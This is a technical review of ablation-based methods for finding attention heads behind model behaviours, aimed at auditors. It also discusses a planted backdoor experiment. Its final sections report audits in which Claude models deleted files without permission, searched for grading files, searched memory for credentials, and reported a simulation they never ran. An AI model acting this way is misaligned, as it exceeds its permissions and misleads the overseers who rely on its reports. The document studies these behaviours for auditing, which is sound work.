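Nikankin and colleagues identified a third head with a specific role in arithmetic, L2H2, which is on none of the methods' lists for either mathematics dataset. Agreement between searches is therefore weak evidence that a list of five heads is complete. All these searches rank heads by how much harm ablating them does, so they can all miss a head whose ablation does little harm.

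The dominant heads do not depend on the dataset used to select them. Heads that sparse regression selected on simple arithmetic lowered accuracy on grade-school math problems by 37.2 points, compared with 40.6 for heads selected on those problems. Heads selected on the math problems lowered arithmetic accuracy by 60.2 points, compared with 67.2 for heads selected on arithmetic. The two lists share two heads, again L16H21 and L15H13.

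The choice of method probably matters more when the effect is spread over many heads. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* found such a case, and there additive scores chose better sets of heads than one-at-a-time ablation did. The scores were not just noise, since a few heads mattered for many different photographs, and photographs of objects with similar meanings produced similar scores.

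### Six models

Bair and colleagues repeated the search on three Llama and three Qwen models. The table shows average accuracy before and after ablating five heads, and the share of the original accuracy lost.

| Model | Mathematics | Share lost | Programming | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.9% to 10.1% | 69% | 32.2% to 25.3% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.7% to 24.8% | 62% | 46.2% to 35.8% | 23% |
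| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.5% to 37.8% | 52% | 58.4% to 46.7% | 20% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 63.5% to 31.9% | 50% | 53.6% to 4.6% | 91% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.6% to 22.1% | 73% | 37.6% to 2.7% | 93% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 45.8% to 22.5% | 51% | 36.0% to 0.0% | 100% |

General performance fell by less than four points in every case. Ablating five random heads in Llama 3.1 8B lowered the mathematics score by 6.0 points and the programming score by 1.2, so the selected heads matter much more than the average head.

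These results only partly support Bair and colleagues' conclusion that larger models concentrate their capabilities in fewer heads. In percentage points, the loss in mathematics rises from the smallest Llama model to the middle one, then stays the same. As a share of the original accuracy, it falls steadily with size. Among the Qwen models, the 7B version loses the most. For programming, model family matters more than size, with five heads accounting for nearly all of Qwen's accuracy but only about a fifth of Llama's. An auditor therefore cannot assume that the same list length will work for different model families.

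### Universal heads and multiple-choice heads

The lists above leave out the universal heads. Bair and colleagues found these in all three Llama models and two of the three Qwen models, always in the first or second layer. One of them, L0H31 in Llama 3.1 8B, attends almost entirely to the marker at the start of the text. This may help other heads direct their attention there when they have nothing to retrieve.

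"Universal" is a slight exaggeration. Ablating L1H29 lowers the mathematics score by 81 points but barely affects swearing or rhyming. Ablating L1H31 lowers the mathematics score just as much, but lowers the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by only 0.2 points. An auditor who used only MMLU to check for side effects would therefore mistake L1H31 for a specialised mathematics head.

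An audit for hazardous knowledge can give misleading results because of a different kind of head. Ablating the five selected heads in Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy only slightly on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, from 72.5% to 72.0% in biology, from 53.2% to 50.0% in chemistry and from 45.9% to 43.3% in cybersecurity. In Llama 3.2 3B, ablating just one head, L0H14, lowered accuracy in all three subjects to about 25%, the score for random guessing among four answers.

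Ablating L0H14 also lowered MMLU from 60.4% to 23.7%, but lowered the mathematics score by only 1.3 points. Bair and colleagues infer that the head serves multiple-choice knowledge questions on any subject. An auditor who looked only at the hazardous-knowledge score might instead conclude that the head stores that knowledge. The ablated model may still be able to explain the hazardous material in its own words, which a multiple-choice score would not show.

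The failure in the 8B model may have occurred because the knowledge is spread over many heads, because other heads compensate when a few are missing, or because the knowledge lies outside the attention heads. Bair and colleagues cite earlier research that traced facts to particular neurons and layers, which a ranking of heads cannot identify.

### SPEX and ProxySPEX

SPEX and its successor ProxySPEX estimate interactions as well as separate effects. Both write the output as a sum with one term for each group of components $T$:

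$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq [N]} (-1)^{|S\cap T|}\,F(T).$$

A group's term is $F(T)$ if an even number of its members are intact and $-F(T)$ if an odd number are intact. These terms come from a Fourier transform for functions of zeros and ones. For "A or B" in the five-component example, the coefficient $F$ is 0.75 for the empty group and −0.25 for A, for B and for the pair A and B. For "C and D", it is 0.25 for the empty group, −0.25 for C and for D, and +0.25 for the pair C and D.

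The additive score at $\alpha = 50\%$ is $-2F(\{i\})$, which is 0.5 for all four components. The sign of the pair's coefficient distinguishes two components that can replace each other from two that are both needed, which the additive scores cannot do. Researchers call the squared coefficients energy. Excluding that of the empty group, they add up to the variance of the output when half of the components are ablated. In both examples, interaction accounts for a third of that variance.

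The $2^N$ coefficients are too many to estimate separately, but Kang and colleagues observed that only a few tend to be large. SPEX designs its masks so that a transform of the outputs sorts the coefficients into 256 buckets and returns the sum for each bucket. If a bucket contains only one large coefficient, SPEX can identify the group it belongs to. To do this, SPEX switches a chosen set of components to the opposite state in every mask, which reverses the coefficient's sign if the set contains an odd number of the group's members. Repeating this with enough different sets determines the group. SPEX chooses the sets with an error-correcting code so that it can tolerate some wrong signs. It then subtracts each coefficient it has found to expose others. With Kang and colleagues' settings, this would take about 38,000 evaluations for 1,024 heads.

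Kang and colleagues applied SPEX to words in prompts, not to model components, but one of their cases shows how a ranking can fail to identify what to change. They gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, and the model answered incorrectly 92% of the time. Estimated Shapley values attributed the errors to the two occurrences of "trolley", but Butler and colleagues later reported that replacing that word with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference. SPEX found an interaction among both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever", and replacing all four words almost eliminated the errors. However, replacing four words is a bigger change than replacing two, so a comparison with four other words would have made the case stronger.

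ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many evaluations because it also relies on the fact that when a group of inputs has a large coefficient, the smaller groups within it usually do too. In two tasks that Butler and colleagues examined, removing one member from an important group left another important group more than 80% of the time. Decision trees suit this pattern, since a tree that has split the data on A can then split each branch on B. ProxySPEX fits many small trees to the outputs under random masks and calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly. At a split on A, the coefficient of a group without A is the average of that group's coefficients in the two branches, and the coefficient of the same group with A added is half their difference. About 200 coefficients are usually enough. The method works less well if a large group matters but its smaller subgroups do not.

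### Interactions among 96 heads

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B, using multiple-choice questions about US history. They studied the first three layers, three middle layers and the last three layers as separate groups of 96 heads. For each group, they evaluated 5,000 random masks on 120 questions and fitted both ProxySPEX and an additive Lasso to the same outputs. They then used each fit to choose which heads to keep when ablating the rest of the group.

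On the other 111 questions, the models pruned with ProxySPEX were more accurate than both those pruned with the Lasso and the best of 5,000 random choices. Each question is worth 0.9 percentage points, so a small difference could be due to chance, but ProxySPEX came first for all three groups of layers and all three numbers of heads kept. Because ProxySPEX and the Lasso used the same masks, the advantage over the Lasso comes from modelling interactions rather than from additional data.

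A method that prunes better may not give an auditor a better shortlist. If two heads are duplicates, a good pruning method keeps one and discards the other. Additive scores rate them equally and tend to keep both or neither, which makes them worse for pruning. But an auditor who wants to find every head that takes part in a behaviour needs to inspect both.

The share of energy from interactions was greater in deeper layers, especially for interactions within a layer. In their later summary, Butler and colleagues say that heads in early layers contribute mostly independently, while most of the contribution in later layers comes from interactions among heads in the same layer. An additive ranking therefore describes early layers better than late ones, at least for this task.

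Part of the interaction within layers may be an artifact of the experiment. When Butler and colleagues ablated some of a layer's heads, they scaled up the output of the others to compensate, so ablating one head changes the strength of every other head in its layer. But they did this in all three groups of layers, so it probably doesn't fully explain why the interaction increases with depth.

Each evaluation took about 1.7 seconds on one H100 GPU, or two and a half hours for 5,000. Covering all 32 layers in 11 groups would take 55,000 evaluations and about 26 hours, which is practical for an important audit but would still miss interactions between heads in different groups.

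### Sparse regression against ProxySPEX

Bair and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with their own method, sparse regression, on grade-school math problems. Ablating the five heads that ProxySPEX chose after 500 evaluations lowered accuracy by 41.9 points. With sparse regression, the drop was 41.1 points after 300 evaluations and 34.1 after 100. They conclude that modelling interactions is unnecessary for their purpose.

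The comparison put ProxySPEX at a disadvantage in some ways and helped it in another. Bair and colleagues lacked the compute to run it with its original 5,000 evaluations, so it had a tenth of the data it was designed for. They also restricted it to layers 14, 15 and 16, while sparse regression searched the whole model. This restriction excluded most heads but made the search much easier. If these layer numbers follow the same convention as the head labels, the 96 candidates included both dominant heads.

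The results also vary too much from run to run to separate the methods. In the three-seed experiment, sparse regression with 300 evaluations caused an average fall of 52.4 points, 11 more than in this comparison. An additive method should also do well on mathematics in this model, because most of the damage comes from ablating two heads that each have a large separate effect. A task where other components strongly compensate for ablated ones would be a better test of whether modelling interactions helps.

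### A planted backdoor

None of these comparisons has a known right answer. The closest thing to one is the blue-square experiment by Shah and colleagues, who planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. Their method for finding the filters responsible uses COAR's scores for a set of target images $T$, here ten with the square, and a set of reference images $R$, the same ten without it. It rates each filter by

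$$\tau_i = \frac{\mu_i(T)-\mu_i(R)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2(T)/|T| + \sigma_i^2(R)/|R|}},$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ are the mean and variance of filter $i$'s score over the images in a set. This is the statistic of a two-sample t-test. A strongly negative value means that the filter lowers the correct-class margin much more, or supports it much less, when the square is present.

Shah and colleagues ablated the 25 filters with the most negative values, about 1% of the total. This raised accuracy from 37% to 84%, reversing about 90% of the loss the square had caused. The correlation between the model's outputs on the same images with and without the square rose from 0.41 to 0.92. Separate maps of which pixels affected each filter suggested that the ablated filters responded to the square.

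This is good evidence that additive scores can find components behind a real fault. But the experimenters knew only what caused the errors, not which filters a perfect ranking would contain, so they could not calculate recall. They also did not try the same edit with filters chosen by one-at-a-time ablation, so the experiment does not show that COAR's many evaluations were necessary. An auditor would also need to know the trigger, or at least have examples of it, to make the ten pairs.

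Shah and colleagues' other edits suggest how many components an auditor might have to consider:

| Fault | Components ablated | Accuracy on affected images |
|---|---|---|
| Poor recognition of waterbirds photographed on land | 210 of 22,720 | 64% to 83% |
| Poor recognition of blond hair in men | 26 of 22,720 | 47% to 85% |
| Misleading text added to a photograph | 300 of 82,944 | 51% to 89% |

The second edit lowered overall accuracy by 5%, while the other two did not. Correcting one photograph of a ballpoint pen, which the model had classified as a keyboard, took only three filters. A shortlist of 20 could cover most of the 26 components in the second row but less than a tenth of those in the other two rows. Some of the ablated components may have contributed little, since Shah and colleagues chose the number that gave the best result on held-out images, not the smallest number that helped.

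### Additive and Shapley rankings of the same components

No published study appears to have ranked the same model components by both additive regression and Shapley values and compared the rankings. Shah and colleagues cite *Neuron Shapley* but did not include it among the four methods they compared with COAR. Studies by Held and Yang and by Fekete and Bjerva calculated Shapley values for attention heads but did not fit additive scores to the same heads. Bair and colleagues compared their method with greedy selection, one-at-a-time ablation and ProxySPEX.

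Kang and colleagues compared the two kinds of score on words and sentences in prompts. According to Butler and colleagues, estimated Shapley values predicted the outputs much less well than the Lasso did, sometimes worse than always predicting the average output. This does not show that the Shapley ranking was worse, because scores can predict outputs badly and still rank words correctly. For example, if any one of ten words is enough to produce an answer (an output of 1), each word has a Shapley value of 0.1. With half of the words masked at random, these values predict an output of about 0.5, but the actual output is almost always 1. The scores still correctly rank the ten words equally, and above any word that has no effect.

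A ProxySPEX fit would make a direct comparison easy, because both kinds of score follow from the same coefficients. Butler and colleagues give the formula for the Shapley value, which one can write as

$$\phi_i = -2F(\{i\}) \;-\; 2\sum_{\substack{T\ni i\\ |T| = 3,5,7,\dots}}\frac{F(T)}{|T|}.$$

The first term is the additive score at $\alpha = 50\%$. The rest is the difference between the Shapley value and the additive score, and it comes only from groups with an odd number of members. For example, when a task needs any two of three components, $F$ is −0.25 for each component and +0.25 for all three together. The additive score is 0.5, and the Shapley value is $0.5 - 2(0.25/3) = 1/3$, as calculated earlier.

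Butler and colleagues break down the energy of the head interactions by layer but not by the number of heads interacting, so their results do not show how much the two kinds of score would differ. Their evaluations of 5,000 masks for each group of layers already provide the data to estimate this difference, so the first comparison, for 96 heads at a time, would need no new evaluations.

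## How can an auditor test a shortlist?

Searches that agree on one model and task may disagree on another, so an auditor needs to test each new shortlist on the model it came from. Each check takes between one and a few hundred evaluations. The checks expose different mistakes, but no combination of them can prove that a list is complete.

### Ablating the whole list

An auditor can ablate the whole shortlist in one evaluation and compare the fall in output with the sum of the components' scores. If the fall is much larger than the sum, some of the components probably replace each other, as the name movers and their backups do in GPT-2 small. If it is much smaller, the components may depend on each other, like the two arithmetic heads in Llama 3.1 8B, or their scores may have been too high.

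Scores on the shortlist are likely to be inflated because some components make the list partly by chance. Suppose that 300 masks each ablate 2% of 1,024 heads, and that accuracy varies by about five points between masks for reasons unrelated to a given head. Each score then has a standard error of about two points, so, as with one-at-a-time ablation, chance alone could give an irrelevant head a score of six or seven. Ablating each listed head once on its own gives a new measurement of its effect, and the sum of these effects is a fairer comparison for the joint effect.

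The auditor also needs to know how much damage ablating a random set of the same size would do. If the shortlist were no better than random, it would do more damage than all 19 of 19 random sets only one time in 20. The random sets should come from the same layers as the shortlist, since ablating an early head can disturb everything after it.

An auditor should also measure how ablating the shortlist affects several unrelated tasks, because a list that does more damage to the target task is not always better. Gong and colleagues measured how well parts of GPT-2 small reproduce the whole model's response to losing its name movers. The response of a circuit without backups differed from the whole model's by 0.47 in the logit difference. Adding the eight heads with the largest effects after the loss narrowed the gap to 0.18, while adding eight chosen by conditional co-ablation narrowed it only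 to 0.24. But the heads with the largest effects were less specific to the task. Ablating them together with the name movers changed the model's predictions on unrelated text more than three times as much as ablating the other eight did.

### Pairs among the leading candidates

Testing every pair is feasible for a small number of leading candidates. The top 20 heads, for example, form 190 pairs. Ablating each head once and each pair once gives every pair's interaction. An auditor can use this test to find two interchangeable heads if both are in the top 20.

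Chance will also produce some apparent interactions. If each ablated run has an error of two points, an interaction calculated from three such runs has an error of about 3.5 points. The largest of 190 interactions could then reach nine points even if none were real, so the auditor should retest the strongest few on new inputs.

Pairwise tests miss a group of three heads if any one of them can produce the behaviour alone, because the output falls only when all three are missing. Testing all 1,140 triples among 20 heads would take more evaluations than the rest of the audit. A quicker test is to take all the candidates that had little effect individually and ablate them together. If the output falls sharply, the auditor can restore each head in turn while keeping the others ablated. Any head that brings the behaviour back belongs to the redundant group. This takes at most 21 evaluations and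 works for redundant groups of any size, provided that all their members are among the candidates.

### New masks and new inputs

An auditor can repeat the ranking with new masks to see how much of it is due to luck. This matters for sparse regression, whose lists varied considerably between random seeds. An auditor who cannot run a second set of 300 masks can fit each half of the first set separately and compare the results, although two halves will usually agree less than two full sets would.

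The overlap between two rankings also gives a rough estimate of how many important heads both have missed. Suppose each ranking finds six heads whose importance further ablations confirm, and four of these are the same. The second ranking has then found two-thirds of the first one's heads. If it has also found two-thirds of all the important heads, there are nine in total. The two rankings have found eight between them, so about one is still missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by counting how many marked animals they catch again. The method assumes that all important heads are equally easy to find. Since backups are harder to find than primary heads, the true number missing is probably higher.

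An auditor can use new inputs to test whether a head matters for the behaviour or only for the examples used to select it. Bair and colleagues selected mathematics and programming heads on 100 problems each, then measured the damage on full datasets. It also helps to vary the inputs in ways that affect which heads the model uses. Kim and colleagues tried different wordings of their question and used sketches and clip art as well as photographs. They concluded that the heads a model uses depend on what an image shows, not on its visual style. A shortlist that works with new wording or a new style could therefore still fail on a new subject.

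Checking a shortlist against a second attribution method is less decisive, because methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods for scoring input features on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. To interpret a disagreement, an auditor needs a record of the output, replacement values and masks used for each ranking.

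### Screening again without the shortlist

An auditor can look for backups outside the shortlist by combining conditional co-ablation with sampled masks. This means keeping the shortlist ablated in every run and drawing new random masks over the remaining heads. Ablating the 1,004 heads outside the top 20 one at a time, both with the shortlist intact and with it ablated, would take about 2,000 evaluations. Ablating each of them together with each of the top 20 would take 20,080 evaluations and would still miss interactions among three or more heads.

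A second screen with 300 masks takes far fewer evaluations but is less precise. If accuracy varies between masks as much as before, the difference between a head's two scores has a standard error of about three points. Across a thousand heads, the largest increase due to chance would be about nine points, so only a strong backup would stand out.

If keeping a set of heads ablated during the second screen reduces accuracy almost to zero, further ablations can't lower it much, and the auditor finds nothing. Including irrelevant heads in that set also makes backups harder to recognise. The auditor should therefore test single heads and pairs before the second screen, then ablate only the heads that those tests support removing, and leave universal heads intact.

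Even exact conditional scores predict repair only weakly. Gong and colleagues compared their scores with how much repair each head did on a separate set of prompts. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of 12 tests across four kinds of mechanism, but it averaged only 0.12. A rising score therefore justifies testing a head further but doesn't prove that it is a backup.

A more direct test is to ablate the shortlist while holding the suspected backups at their normal outputs, as Gong and colleagues did with the documented backups. Holding the eight heads chosen by conditional co-ablation in the same way lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.03 for the eight heads with the largest effects after the loss of the name movers.

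Gong and colleagues also reduced false alarms caused by normalisation, which can alter the apparent effect of every head after an ablated one. When they ran the ablated model with the intact model's normalisation factors, the documented backups kept about 80% of their increase, while the average change for other heads fell below zero. This raised the ROC-AUC from 0.941 to 0.983.

### An illustrative budget

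The following budget for a model with 1,024 heads illustrates how these checks could fit together. Nobody has tested it as a complete procedure.

| Step | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Rank all heads using random masks | 300 |
| Ablate each of the top 20 alone | 20 |
| Ablate every pair among the top 20 | 190 |
| Screen the other heads with the shortlist ablated | 300 |
| Total | 810 |

Sampling a single random order for the Shapley value would take 1,025 evaluations. The difference of 215 would cover the intact baseline, the joint ablation, 19 random sets and the search for larger redundant groups, and leave more than 150 for new inputs and unrelated tasks. However, this budget is enough only if the auditor already knows a suitable ablation fraction, and searching for one could easily double the total.

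This procedure would still miss some important heads. Suppose that any one of three heads outside the top 20 is enough for the behaviour. With 2% of heads ablated in each run, the chance that any of the 600 random masks ablates all three is only about one in 200. For a redundant pair outside the top 20, the chance is about one in five, and a single such run would not be enough to identify the two heads. The procedure also tests only attention heads, so it cannot find a behaviour that depends mainly on neurons elsewhere in the network.

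### Limits of inputs and access

Attribution scores describe only what happens on the inputs the auditor used. If Shah and colleagues had tested their classifier only on ordinary photographs, no attribution method could have linked any filter to the blue square. A random sample of 100 inputs has about a 1% chance of including a behaviour that occurs on one input in 10,000.

One solution is to start from cases where the behaviour has already occurred. Anthropic did this in its 2026 audit of its model Claude Mythos Preview. Investigators collected real coding sessions in which the model had taken destructive actions without permission, such as deleting files the user hadn't asked it to delete. They cut off each session just before the action and had the model continue from there. An ablation study could also use the share of continuations that contain a destructive action as its output, though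 each evaluation would require many continuations.

Ablation also requires access to a model's internals. Bair and colleagues could study Llama and Qwen because anyone can download the weights. An auditor who can only send prompts cannot ablate components. They can still mask parts of a prompt, but that ranks the prompt's words rather than the model's components. A developer could run the ablations an auditor specifies and return the outputs without releasing the weights, but the auditor would have to trust that the developer had run them correctly.

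### How published audits choose what to inspect

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic's investigators chose what to inspect by starting from concepts that worried them, not by ranking components by ablation, although they have full access to Claude. They worked mainly with features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that re-express a layer's activations as a combination of many simpler patterns. They listed concepts including deception, unsafe behaviour and cheating on tasks, and used contrasting pairs of examples to find the matching features. They then flagged training transcripts in which one of these features was active above the 99th percentile of a comparison set. Claude grouped the transcripts, and people reviewed the most concerning groups. In one transcript, a feature for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched for files that would reveal how its work would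 be graded.

A feature can be active without influencing behaviour, so the investigators also used steering, which adds a vector to the residual stream to strengthen or weaken a representation. They tested whether a large set of features and other vectors affected destructive actions. Strengthening vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. An auditor who had tested only concepts related to danger would have missed this. Ranking by random ablation does not depend on expectations about which concepts matter, so it could supplement a list of suspicious concepts.

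The experiment closest to ablation suppressed representations of being tested. In simulated audits, Anthropic had found signs that the model recognised the test in 7.6% of its turns, usually without mentioning it. Suppressing three related vectors in an earlier version of the model modestly increased its cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions, but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. This shows that the representations affected some of the audit results, but doesn't identify which attention heads or other components produce those representations.

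Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a different approach, which started with transcripts that behavioural monitoring had flagged as concerning. A Claude-based investigator then read the model's activations with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates an activation into a written description. In one case, the model reported the results of a game simulation that it had not run. The description of its internal state at that point indicated that it "never actually ran it in the session". This analysis looked for differences between what the model represented and what it wrote, and did not use component ablation. Training does not explicitly reward such autoencoders for faithful descriptions, so an auditor needs other evidence to confirm them.

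Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it in a blind test of whether an audit could succeed. The teams' methods included analysing the training data, using sparse autoencoders and testing the model's behaviour. A similar exercise could test a procedure for making shortlists. One group would plant a behaviour that depends on known components, including backups, and another group would try to find those components without being told which they were.

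### From a component to an explanation

An auditor can find an important component without learning what it does. In the Mythos Preview audit, a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active while the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials. Weakening the feature reduced this behaviour because the model attempted the task by ordinary means instead. Moderately strengthening it also reduced the behaviour, because the model identified the danger and refused. An auditor who only weakened the feature might conclude that it only promotes credential theft and remove it, even though it also helps the model to refuse.

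Attention patterns can also mislead an auditor. Kim and colleagues found that the heads that attend most to an image do not necessarily contribute most to the answer. Bair and colleagues cite earlier work which found that, even when researchers know which weights store something, editing those weights may not be the best way to change the model's behaviour.

A component's role can also change with further training. Anthropic found that the effects of individual features often changed during post-training, the stage that turns a general text predictor into an assistant. A shortlist made for one version of a model may therefore be wrong for the next. An auditor can check whether the 20 leading heads still matter by ablating them again, which takes only 20 evaluations, but finding heads that have since become important requires a new screen.
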